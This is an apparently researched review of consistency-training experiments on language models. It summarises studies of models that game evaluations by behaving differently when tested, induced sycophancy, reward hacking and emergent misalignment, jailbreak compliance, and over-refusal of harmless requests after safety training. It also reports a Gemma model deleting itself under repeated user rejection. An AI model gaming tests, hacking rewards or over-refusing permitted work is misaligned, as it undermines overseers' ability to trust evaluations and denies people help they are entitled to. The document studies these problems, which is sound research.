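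In a reply to that post, Jannes Elstner, a co-author of the rate-matching paper, objected that the model might come to treat every training input as a test. In the example, it would then misbehave on 2% of both the test prompts and the supposed deployment prompts, leaving training no gap to correct. It could still misbehave 20% of the time in real deployment. A frozen teacher or an anchor wouldn't help, because the reference rate would have been wrong from the start.

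Some evidence suggests that models do not clearly separate training from evaluation. OpenAI describes a model that referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while reasoning about how to get a good grade. If training looks like a test to the model, it may be hard to find a reference prompt that reveals how it behaves in deployment. Real user conversations could help for chat and coding, but developers have fewer realistic examples of rarer, high-stakes tasks.

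*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* instead trains models on synthetic documents about cooperating with evaluators, so that they behave in tests as they would in deployment even when they recognize the test. This closed 70–100% of the gap in five of the eight settings. The developer doesn't have to make training prompts look like deployment, but the model's cooperativeness still has to generalize to tests it hasn't seen.

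Imran and colleagues have tested their proposal, rate matching, only on multiple-choice questions with two fairly small models, and they warn that consistency in training may not extend to deployment. If some other part of training strongly rewards evaluation gaming, a model might learn to look consistent only where developers check, which would give them false confidence.

For now, they recommend keeping a consistency-trained copy alongside the main model and comparing the two on the same tests. A large difference could mean that the main model is gaming the tests, but it could also be a side effect of the extra training. The consistency-trained copy shouldn't be the one that users get, because the model uses the same weights in tests and in deployment, and rewarding misbehavior in tests could also increase it in deployment.

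## What happens when the behavior being copied is already bad?

When the model supplying the targets already has a fault, consistency training can make it worse, but can also make it less common. The most direct evidence comes from Africa and Mani at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had already asked whether consistency methods could train misalignment away and warned that some might cause it. Africa and Mani deliberately gave open models one of four faults, trained them for consistency, and measured the fault again. Sycophancy usually did not improve and often got worse, while two other faults usually became less common.

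### Building models with known faults

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a known fault so that they can study that fault. The name comes from biology, where researchers study mice partly to learn about people. Africa and Mani used five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. For each fault, they trained five copies of each smaller model, with different random seeds, and one copy of each larger model, for a total of 108 organisms across all the faults.

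| Fault | Training data | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | About 20 math problems in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Does it also confirm wrong answers? | 77.6% |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | About 1,000 examples of gaming low-stakes tasks | 24 tasks, some with a leaked password or a choice of lenient grader | 76.1% |
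| Emergent misalignment (broad bad behavior after training on one narrow kind) | 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions, scored by GPT-4o | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | About 2,000 restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" goes with a positive rating | 4,279 reviews that break the pattern | 40.3% |

The sycophancy data contained no sycophancy, because the user was right every time. The models learned to confirm whatever the user said.

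The experiment had three phases:

1. Africa and Mani fine-tuned an ordinary model on the faulty data to create the organism.
2. The organism answered new prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into training labels.
3. They fine-tuned the organism on those labels and compared its fault rate with the rate after phase 1.

Five of the seven methods work this way, and they differ in how they produce the labels:

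- **Self-confidence** samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- **Diverse decoding** generates three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
- **Multi-view consistency** asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and one in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer only if it agrees with at least one of the others.
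- **Self-refinement** has the model draft an answer and then improve it.
- **Self-rewarding** has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the answer.

The other two methods, ACT and BCT, train directly on pairs of clean and wrapped prompts.

### What the runs showed

Africa and Mani used the share of runs in which the fault became less common as their main measure, because the size of the change varied so much between runs. Diverse decoding, for example, reduced reward hacking by 27.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points and a fifth of the runs did not improve.

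A limitation of this measure is that it counts a drop of half a point the same as a drop of 50, and counts a run with no change as a failure to improve. This could matter for sycophancy, since some organisms may have started so close to 100% that they had little room to get worse.

The table covers the smaller models. Each cell gives the share of runs that improved, then the average change in the fault rate in percentage points, so a negative change is an improvement.

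| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2)* |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view consistency | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
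| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
| ACT | 100% (−55.2)* | 95% (−17.2)* | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8)* |
| BCT | 95% (−48.5)* | 95% (−17.5)* | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |

Asterisks mark the six results that remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. With 28 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance, so Africa and Mani required a p-value below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The 10-point rise in sycophancy under BCT has a p-value of 0.26, far above that threshold.

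The paper's text sometimes gives 74% instead of 80% for diverse decoding on reward hacking because the lower figure includes two runs on 70B models, neither of which improved. The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but its tables add up to 682, apparently because the total counts the 80 ACT runs and 80 BCT runs as 80 runs rather than 160.

Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. The reward hacking figure depends heavily on ACT and BCT. Without those two methods it drops to 53% (72 of 135 runs), while the sycophancy figure stays at 25%. The pooled p-values are too low because they treat every run as independent. The 174 sycophancy runs, for example, come from at most 27 organisms, each of which went through several methods.

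ACT and BCT may have produced such large improvements partly by damaging the models. After training, average accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, was 28% for ACT and 26% for BCT. Guessing would give 25%, and the five other methods averaged about 52%. A model that can barely answer a question may also be unable to hard-code a test, and most of the reward-hacking tests would count that as good behavior. The emergent misalignment test is less likely to reward damage because it discards incoherent answers. On the sycophancy test, damage could make a model look worse, because the judge had to choose between "agreed" and "corrected" and could label a muddled reply "agreed" if it didn't correct the user.

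Africa and Mani describe this pattern as trading capability for safety. It is hard to tell how much capability the models lost, because the reported figures conflict. The same 482 runs average about 52% on MMLU when grouped by method and about 33% when grouped by starting model.

### When picking the best answer makes things worse

Africa and Mani also offer a theory of when consistency training should amplify a fault. It applies to methods that sample k answers to a prompt, score them, and train on the highest-scoring one. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned:

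$$\eta(s) = P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

They prove that if η(s) rises with the score, the selected answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and the risk never falls as k grows. If η(s) falls with the score, selection reduces misalignment. This is because the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection moves the labels toward higher scores.

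For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and are misaligned 60% of the time, while the other half score low and are misaligned 20% of the time. The selected answer is a low scorer only if all k answers are, which has a probability of 0.5ᵏ. The chance that it is misaligned is therefore

$$0.6\,(1 - 0.5^k) + 0.2 \times 0.5^k$$

This gives 40% for k = 1 (no selection), 50% for k = 2 and 57.5% for k = 4. The result cannot exceed 60%, the rate among high scorers. If high scorers were the safer half, the same values of k would give 40%, 30% and 22.5%.

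Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a similar condition for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Sycophancy rises when the original model's answers that endorse the user's belief tend to earn more reward than its other answers. Neither result requires the score to measure agreement with the user. A score for fluency or confidence would have the same effect if sycophantic answers happened to be more fluent or confident.

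### Why selection explains little of the data

When Africa and Mani estimated η(s), most of the curves were nearly flat. One of the steeper curves was for reward hacking in the 70B instruction-tuned Llama model, where the misalignment rate ranged from 47% to 56% across ten score bands. If the rate rose steadily with the score, picking the best of three answers would raise it by only two or three points, but reward hacking in the 70B models rose by 23 points on average.

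They single out the reward-hacking curve for the 8B instruction-tuned model as steeper and connect it with the amplification at 70B. But they describe the top-scoring answers on that curve as *less* misaligned than the bottom-scoring ones. In that case, their theorem predicts that selection reduces reward hacking, and reward hacking did fall in that model, by 14.9 points on average.

They also varied k directly, using the base 8B Llama model and reward hacking. The table gives the change in the reward-hacking rate.

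| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| Diverse decoding | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

If selection caused the improvement, the improvement should be zero at k = 1 and grow with k. Instead, k = 1 was the best setting for two methods and close to the best for the third.

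Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from a shift in distribution, meaning that the labels differ as a group from what the organism normally writes. A standard fact about likelihood training shows why some difference is necessary. If the labels y are random samples from the model's own distribution p, the expected update at the start of training is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

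Training on the labels therefore has a systematic effect only if they differ from the model's ordinary output. With all five labeling methods they do, even when the method doesn't choose among answers. Some methods sample at a low temperature, which favors likely words, while others rewrite the answer or add a score to it.

An experiment with borrowed labels also suggests that the source of the labels matters, although the results are hard to interpret. Africa and Mani replaced up to half of the organism's labels with labels from another model. Labels from an 8B Llama model doubled the reduction in reward hacking, from 19.5% to 39.0%, while labels from a stronger 70B model shrank it from 24.9% to 2.4%. Both starting figures are from the condition with no labels replaced, so the five-point difference between them gives an idea of the noise. The paper also reports an initial reward hacking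 rate of 22.78%, which could not fall by 39 percentage points, so either that baseline is wrong or the changes are relative.

### The greedy self-training control

Africa and Mani ran a control called greedy self-training to separate the effect of consistency from the effect of training on a model's own output. The organism wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next word, and then trained on all of its answers without any scoring, filtering or revision. They ran this control 20 times for each fault.

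| Fault | Runs that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 70% | −7.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 80% | −0.8 points |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | +1.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 30% | −0.7 points |

For reward hacking and emergent misalignment, the control did about as well as most of the labeling methods, so training on the organism's own answers may be enough to weaken those faults. A simple account of confirmation bias might instead predict more misbehavior, since the reward-hacking organisms already misbehaved on about three quarters of the tests and the control trained them on their most likely answers. Perhaps they misbehaved less on the prompts that supplied the labels, in which case further training would weaken what phase 1 had taught them.

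The control did not raise sycophancy on average, while the five labeling methods raised it by an average of 4.1 points. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that scoring and selection drive the increase, but their other results weaken the case. By their main measure, only 30% of the control runs improved, little better than the 24% for self-refinement and self-rewarding, which don't choose among answers. Diverse decoding does choose among answers, yet it slightly reduced average sycophancy.

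The most informative comparison is between multi-view consistency and the control, because both generate answers greedily and differ mainly in that multi-view consistency drops answers that change with the format. In matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did. The difference (p = 0.042) would not be significant after correcting for the several methods compared, but it suggests that keeping only stable answers can favor sycophantic ones.

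Using a separate reward model to choose answers, a common step in training commercial models, reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. The result is statistically significant, but sycophancy rose by an average of just 1.5 points.

### Are stable faults amplified and brittle ones suppressed?

Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable the bad behavior is. Sycophancy is a single strategy that works in almost any conversation, and the sycophantic answers they read followed a rigid template of validation and praise. Reward hacking took many forms, such as repeating the same question to inflate a count or trying to guess the test cases. A method that rewards consistency should therefore strengthen sycophancy and weaken reward hacking.

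Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and that 90% of the sycophantic answers stay the same when the format changes, compared with 60% of the honest ones. If training keeps only the answers that stay the same, 60% of the labels will be sycophantic. If only 30% of the sycophantic answers had stayed the same, their share would have dropped to 33%.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar when they trained models on their own majority votes and mixed jailbreak prompts into the data. Training usually strengthened whichever behavior was already dominant, but one small model that had complied with 74% of a set of jailbreaks ended up complying with none. They explain that refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they count as the same answer in the vote, while harmful answers all end differently.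 The result therefore depends on how concentrated a behavior is as well as how often it occurs. If a model complies 60% of the time in many different ways and refuses 40% of the time in one way, refusal wins the vote.

Africa and Mani's direct evidence comes from comparing an 8B model's labels with a 70B model's labels on the same prompts. The two models' outputs differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This measures whether two models agree, but the theory is about whether one model gives the same answer when the prompt changes. The tasks also differ. The sycophancy prompts all ask about greatest common divisors, which leaves less room for outputs to vary, whatever the model's faults.

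Other results fit the explanation less well. Rating a restaurant highly because a review mentions ambiance seems like a very stable habit, yet consistency training had no overall effect on it. Multi-view consistency selects for stability more directly than any other method, but it hardly changed reward hacking. Africa and Mani proposed that reward hacking increased in the 70B models because larger models hack more coherently. They may be right, but the same reasoning would predict that emergent misalignment also becomes harder to remove at that size, whereas it improved in every run. The explanation would be more convincing if someone first measured how stable each fault is and then predicted the direction of the change.

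Africa and Mani also found that consistency training mainly removed mild misalignment. When they counted only answers to the open-ended questions that scored below 20 out of 100 for alignment with human values, the average reduction in misalignment was 1.6 points. When they counted all answers below 40, it was 6.7 points. They suggest that deeply established misalignment may survive the training.

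### Base models, instruction-tuned models and size

The rise in sycophancy under the five labeling methods comes almost entirely from one model. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average. In the instruction-tuned version it fell by 0.2 points. The average rise over all five small models was 4.1 points, so if each model contributed equally, sycophancy in the four models other than base Llama rose by only about 0.2 points on average. Most of their runs still failed to improve, but by this estimate their average changes were tiny or canceled out.

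Africa and Mani credit RLHF with protecting the instruction-tuned model, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF because that model also went through supervised training on example conversations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tests three open models at each stage of training, finds that sycophancy is usually well established by the end of pretraining and supervised instruction tuning. That is a reason to look at every stage, although the finding concerns where sycophancy comes from rather than what consistency training does to it. Different starting rates could also matter, since an organism that already agrees with nearly every wrong answer can't become much more sycophantic.

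The results for larger models rest on very little data. Each row below comes from ten runs that start from only two organisms.

| Fault | Small models, runs that improved | 70B models, runs that improved | 70B models, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0% | +23.0 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | 100% | −22.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 46% | 90% | −25.5 points |
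| Sycophancy | 24% | 40% | +8.2 points |

The reversal for reward hacking is large enough to take seriously, so a developer can't assume a result from an 8B model will hold for a larger one. But the reversal doesn't establish a trend with model size, because an accident in training either organism would have affected five runs at once. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory, and they did not test ACT or BCT at 70B.

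### More compliance with harmful requests

Africa and Mani also ran StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how far a model complies with forbidden requests. The organisms averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 afterward, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. None of the four faults involved harmful requests, so the increase reflects a loss of good behavior outside the training data rather than entrenchment of those faults.

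The conclusion in one appendix that consistency training restored safety depends on treating higher scores as safer. Lower scores are safer on this benchmark, which is how the main text and the figure's caption interpret them. On that scale, the 46.5% of runs that "improve" on both measures in the appendix reduced the fault being tested for but made the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

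The cause of the rise is less clear. A model that tries to comply but writes something useless also scores near zero on StrongREJECT, so part of the rise could come from organisms regaining the ability to write coherent answers. Any further fine-tuning might also have had this effect. Khattar and colleagues found that adding 50 harmless instruction-following prompts to their training data made three models more likely to comply with jailbreaks. Comparing StrongREJECT scores with those from greedy self-training would help to show whether consistency contributed to the rise.

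### How far the results apply to ordinary models

A fault that a model picked up from 20 math problems may respond to training differently from one that developed over months of ordinary training. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a post, tests several published collections of model organisms, including emergently misaligned ones, and argues that they behave unrealistically. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried to produce emergent misalignment in 12 open models and found that it was far from universal. If the fault is that hard to induce, its disappearance after a little more fine-tuning may be due more to its fragility than to consistency training. Africa and Mani acknowledge that artificial faults may be poor substitutes for natural ones, and they did not test deliberate deception, which they expect to be stable.

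The rise in sycophancy under ACT and BCT seems to conflict with the results of Irpan and colleagues, who used both methods to reduce it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary chat models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly not sycophantic, so matching those answers spread good behavior. The organisms were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts.

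Their example pair complicates this explanation. The wrapped prompt contains a wrong answer and a question about whether it is right, while the clean prompt is just a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The clean prompt gives the model no opinion to agree with, although the model might still open with the same empty praise. The training procedure may also contribute to the difference. Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned on saved answers, but the appendix to Africa and Mani's paper describes a version of BCT that recomputes its targets at every step and matches word probabilities wherever the two prompts overlap. These complications and the near-chance MMLU scores make the ACT and BCT runs weaker evidence of entrenchment than their large effects suggest.

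Better targets can make BCT useful even for a model with a known fault. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah studied models that behave well under normal prompts but misbehave when a prompt resembles one from their training. They used the models' responses to normal prompts as targets, and BCT reduced the misbehavior. Africa also supervised that project.

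## What good behavior has consistency training cost in language models?

Consistency training has made ordinary chat models refuse more harmless requests and has sometimes destroyed much of their general ability. In one experiment, it may also have caused leveling down in the strict sense. These models had good behavior to lose because they mostly behaved well on clean prompts before training, unlike models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic or dishonest.

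Such losses can have two causes other than leveling down. One is over-generalized refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests that were not in the training pairs. The other is ordinary fine-tuning damage, which appears after any similar amount of training, whether or not it is meant to improve consistency.

### Over-refusal after jailbreak training

Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, to resist jailbreaks. They used only requests that the model refused without a jailbreak, so every BCT target was a refusal. BCT cut the attack success rate against Gemini on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered from 93.8% to 75.5%.

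The table gives attack success on ClearHarm and the average share of harmless requests answered on XSTest and WildJailbreak.

| Model | Attack success: untrained / BCT / ACT | Harmless requests answered: untrained / BCT / ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 2.1 / 16.9 | 82.5 / 79.8 / 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 3.5 / 13.5 | 83.9 / 81.3 / 85.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 33.7 / 72.4 | 93.8 / 89.2 / 94.8 |
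| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 11.0 / 56.3 | 95.1 / 91.2 / 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 2.9 / 52.2 | 93.8 / 75.5 / 88.3 |

BCT lowered helpfulness by less than five points on the Gemma models, so the 18-point drop on Gemini is the exception. ACT usually didn't lower helpfulness, but on the newer models it also stopped far fewer attacks. Training Gemini with both methods at once gave almost the same result as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT updates far outweighed those from ACT, whose loss had a very small weight.

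Most of Gemini's decline came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. These prompts are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, such as (to invent an example) a demand that a character with no rules explain how to bake bread. A model that had learned to ignore the jailbreak wording would answer them, as it would the plain question. Gemini seems to have partly learned to treat that wording as a reason to refuse, a lesson that fits the training data perfectly.

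The first of Irpan and colleagues' three replies to the over-refusal concerns how they chose which trained model to report. They tried several learning rates and picked the run with the highest harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation data. The harmonic mean depends more on the lower of the two scores, so it favors large safety gains in a model that starts out unsafe. On the test figures, averaged over both sets of attacks, BCT would score 84, ACT 73 and the untrained model 58. A hypothetical milder run that blocked 75% of attacks and answered 90% of harmless requests would score 82, below BCT.

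They also say that some milder BCT settings improved safety less but caused less over-refusal. A developer who cared more about helpfulness could choose one of those, though the published test results cover only the selected runs. They expect that training on the usual mix of harmless requests and helpful answers would solve the problem. This is plausible, because such data would show the model wrappers that don't call for refusal, but they didn't test it.

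The loss looks like over-generalized refusal, and one comparison suggests that training for consistency is not itself the cause. The researchers also fine-tuned models on refusals written by an older model, which is ordinary supervised training without self-consistency. On Gemma 3 27B, this reduced the share of harmless requests answered to 77%, compared with 91% under BCT. On Gemini, the share fell to 85%, a smaller drop than under BCT. Training only on refusals seems to cause over-refusal whichever model wrote them. A more direct test would put harmless requests in the same wrappers, train on the model's answers to the unwrapped requests, and check whether the over-refusal disappears.

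Consistency training may also make a model's refusals less helpful. Irpan and colleagues noticed that BCT-trained Gemini tended to refuse directly, while ACT-trained Gemini explained more. When asked how to make a dangerous opioid, both models refused, but only the ACT model gave the number of an addiction helpline. They suggest that training a model to match exact words makes its replies less varied.

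The sycophancy experiments give better evidence about clean prompts, because they measured accuracy on MMLU questions with no user opinion attached. BCT barely changed Gemini's accuracy, which went from 90.3% to 89.1%, and slightly raised accuracy on the two 27B Gemma models. ACT lowered Gemini's accuracy to 87.8%. This drop could be leveling down, but ACT barely changed Gemini's sycophancy, so the lost accuracy didn't come with greater consistency. Ordinary fine-tuning damage is a likelier explanation. Training on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 did far more harm, reducing Gemini's accuracy to 66.4%.

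### Training on the model's own attempts

Han and colleagues blame many of BCT's side effects on its saved answers. A model that trains on fixed text can memorize the wording without learning the behavior behind it. Their alternative, on-policy consistency training, has the model write its own response to the wrapped prompt and then corrects that response token by token. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model as it currently is.)

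The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that sees the clean prompt x, while the student sees the wrapped prompt x̃. The student writes a response y, and each token in it gets a penalty:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here π_θ is the student's probability for the token, π_T is the teacher's, and y_{<t} is everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student is given the phishing request framed as a film scene and begins with "Title", which it gives a probability of 60%. The teacher, given the plain request, gives that word 0.3%. The penalty is ln(0.6/0.003), or about 5.3, so training makes "Title" less likely. If the student instead begins with "I'm", which it gives 20% and the teacher gives 90%, the penalty is about −1.5, so training makes "I'm" more likely.

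Averaged over the student's responses, the sum of these penalties is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which is zero only when the two give the same probabilities. BCT would instead train the student on a saved refusal, without penalizing the film scene it was about to write. The new method is weaker once the student has written a compliant opening, because the teacher then predicts the next word as a continuation of that opening and may give further compliance a fairly high probability. Most of the correction therefore probably comes from the penalties on the first few words.

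Han and colleagues tested sycophancy with multiple-choice questions to which they added a user's wrong suggestion. The table shows how often each model chose the suggested option, and how often it chose the same option when nobody had suggested it. (The second set of figures follows from subtracting the cue effect they report from the first.)

| Model | With the suggestion: untrained / BCT / on-policy | Without it: untrained / BCT / on-policy |
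|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 / 12.9 / 8.6 | 6.2 / 6.3 / 6.1 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 / 12.0 / 8.9 | 5.5 / 5.4 / 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 / 8.7 / 6.7 | 5.3 / 5.4 / 5.5 |

This is leveling up, because the gap shrank as the models made fewer mistakes when the user suggested one, while their error rate without a suggestion hardly changed. Both methods had this effect, although the on-policy method closed much more of the gap.

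For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues built an attacker that adapts to each defense. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write jailbreaks against one particular target, rewarding it when the target complied. At test time, the attacker had eight sessions of five attempts for each of 83 harmful tasks that it hadn't trained on. It broke the untrained models on 94% to 100% of the tasks. After BCT, it succeeded on 16.9% for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for Qwen3-8B and none for gpt-oss-20b. After on-policy training, it succeeded on only one task across all three models. (The paper's abstract and main text give other averages for BCT, which don't match its detailed results.)

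### Lost capabilities

gpt-oss-20b's perfect score after BCT is misleading because the model had lost most of its abilities. Han and colleagues tested the jailbreak-trained models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and IFEval (prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit).

| Model | GPQA: untrained / BCT / on-policy | MATH-500 | IFEval |
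|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

BCT reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on science and mathematics, and to 10.2% on IFEval. The model scored 3.5% on GPQA, the science test, where guessing would give 25%. A model that had merely forgotten its science would score about 25%, so this one must usually be failing to give a usable answer. It may be refusing the questions, or its output may have broken down. Han and colleagues say that BCT made this model refuse too much, which suggests that it was refusing. Counting the refusals and unreadable answers on GPQA would show which explanation is right.

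There is also evidence of ordinary fine-tuning damage. The same model, gpt-oss-20b, still lost 15 to 35 points on these benchmarks when it was trained with BCT against sycophancy, with no refusals as targets. It seems fragile under this kind of training. While preparing the sycophancy data, the researchers found and removed malformed examples with no reasoning in them, which had taught the model to skip reasoning and made it collapse.

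The comparison with on-policy training isn't entirely fair to BCT either. For gpt-oss-20b, BCT used a learning rate ten times as high and made about 112 updates (nine passes through 100 training prompts in batches of 8), while on-policy training made about 16 (five passes through the same prompts in batches of 32). Some of BCT's damage could come from the higher learning rate and extra updates rather than from training for consistency. Running BCT again at a lower learning rate would help to separate these causes, as would fine-tuning the model on its own answers to ordinary questions with BCT's original learning rate and number of updates.

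Qwen3-4B's science and mathematics scores held up after BCT, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 84.3% to 45.3%. General damage or widespread refusal would probably have lowered all three scores. Jailbreak training teaches a model to respond as if much of the prompt weren't there, and Qwen3-4B may have over-generalized this and learned to disregard legitimate instructions too.

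On-policy training also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores, by about 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500. The drop in mathematics was nearly as large as under BCT. The paper's title includes the phrase "minimal capability degradation", which fairly describes gpt-oss-20b's results on science and mathematics but not Qwen3-8B's.

### Safety reminders and over-refusal in Llama

Han and colleagues also used their method to train models to give safety warnings without being asked. The teacher's prompt contains a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes. The student's prompt leaves it out, and the student has to learn to mention it anyway. This time the prompt with the extra text is the reference.

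The on-policy method did at least as well as supervised training on all three models tested. But Llama-3.1-8B showed some over-refusal on a companion test of harmless questions about similar topics, where its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.81. Supervised training did no better on this test, so the problem wasn't specific to the on-policy method.

The drop is hard to translate into a number of refusals. For each safety fact, the score is the fraction of nine thresholds that the model's pass rate reaches, and these fractions are averaged over all the facts. The thresholds cluster near the top, starting at 100%, 99%, 98%, 96% and 92%. A model that answers every harmless question about cherry tomatoes reaches all nine and scores 1 for that fact, while a model that answers 97% of them reaches six and scores 0.67. A few extra refusals can noticeably lower the total, which fits the researchers' interpretation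 that Llama over-refuses on a few facts.

This is over-generalized refusal, and the training signal may have encouraged it. The teacher had instructions to answer helpfully and not to refuse, but in one published training example, its response to a question about using dry ice in an unventilated room begins by declining to advise. The main safety test also counts a refusal as a pass. Scoring refusals and helpful warnings separately would show how much of the safety gain came from each.

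### Calm replies and a disputed jailbreak result

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tested whether consistency training could keep a model's replies steady when a user keeps rejecting them. Gemma-3-27B answered a question, and for 20 turns the user said something like "that's not right, try again", even if the answer was correct. The model's replies became increasingly desperate. Before consistency training, when the system prompt offered the model a command to delete itself, the model used it in 42% of ordinary conversations and 47% of those about math puzzles.

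The researchers trained the model to answer questions in the contexts that had produced distressed replies as it would answer them without that context. This training, BCT, eliminated highly distressed replies at turn 20 and almost eliminated self-deletion. The table compares it with three methods that match internal states: ACT, AttCT (which matches attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) and MLPCT (which matches activations in the parts of the network that process each token separately). The control is a model fine-tuned on 1,868 ordinary instructions.

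| Measure (%, except the persona scores) | Untrained | Control | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly distressed at turn 20, ordinary chats | 62.4 | 78.4 | 0 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Highly distressed at turn 20, math puzzles | 89.3 | 46.7 | 0 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 94.7 |
| Harmful requests refused (ClearHarm) | 49 | 65 | 87 | 34 | 39 | 36 |
| Agreement with users' opinions | 90.7 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
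| Persona score, facts before the question | 52.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Persona score, facts after the question | 77.8 | 67.8 | 48.0 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 80.8 |

The main text of *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* contradicts the third row. It says that calmness training with BCT raised the *attack success rate* on ClearHarm from 0.49 to 0.87 because the model had learned to stay engaged when it should have refused. Gautam, Shah and colleagues repeat this in a post summarizing the work. But the paper's appendix gives 0.49 and 0.87 as *refusal* rates, where higher is safer. Shah's earlier post on the same experiment, *Gemma Gets Help*, also says that refusals rose from 49% to 87%.

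The two versions can't both be right, since an attack success rate of 87% would mean the model refused only about 13% of requests. The refusal version has better support, because it includes a sample size of 179, results for every other method, and an appendix that shows how much of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning. The mix-up would be easy to miss because untrained Gemma refuses about half of these requests, so 0.49 looks reasonable under either label. The best-known example of calmness training weakening a model's safety is therefore probably a labeling error, and the training probably improved safety. None of these sources tested whether the model also began refusing harmless requests.

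The methods that match internal states cut refusals by 10 to 15 points. This decline seems to be a side effect of their particular objectives. Ordinary fine-tuning can't explain it, because that raised refusals to 65%. It isn't leveling down either, because the training pairs contained no harmful requests.

The same methods also made replies in ordinary chats more distressed, as did ordinary fine-tuning to a lesser extent. The researchers' explanation is that matching internal states requires corresponding tokens in both prompts. Here the clean prompt is a single question and the wrapped one is a long argument, so most of the text has no counterpart. Training could then lower the loss without making the replies calmer. The results for math puzzles and self-deletion were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests, and self-deletion fell slightly in five of the six comparisons.

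The control is most useful for interpreting the fourth row. Every trained model agreed more often with users' stated opinions, by three to four points, and the control agreed most often. The increase is ordinary damage from fine-tuning, but without the control it would have looked like evidence that calmness training makes models sycophantic.

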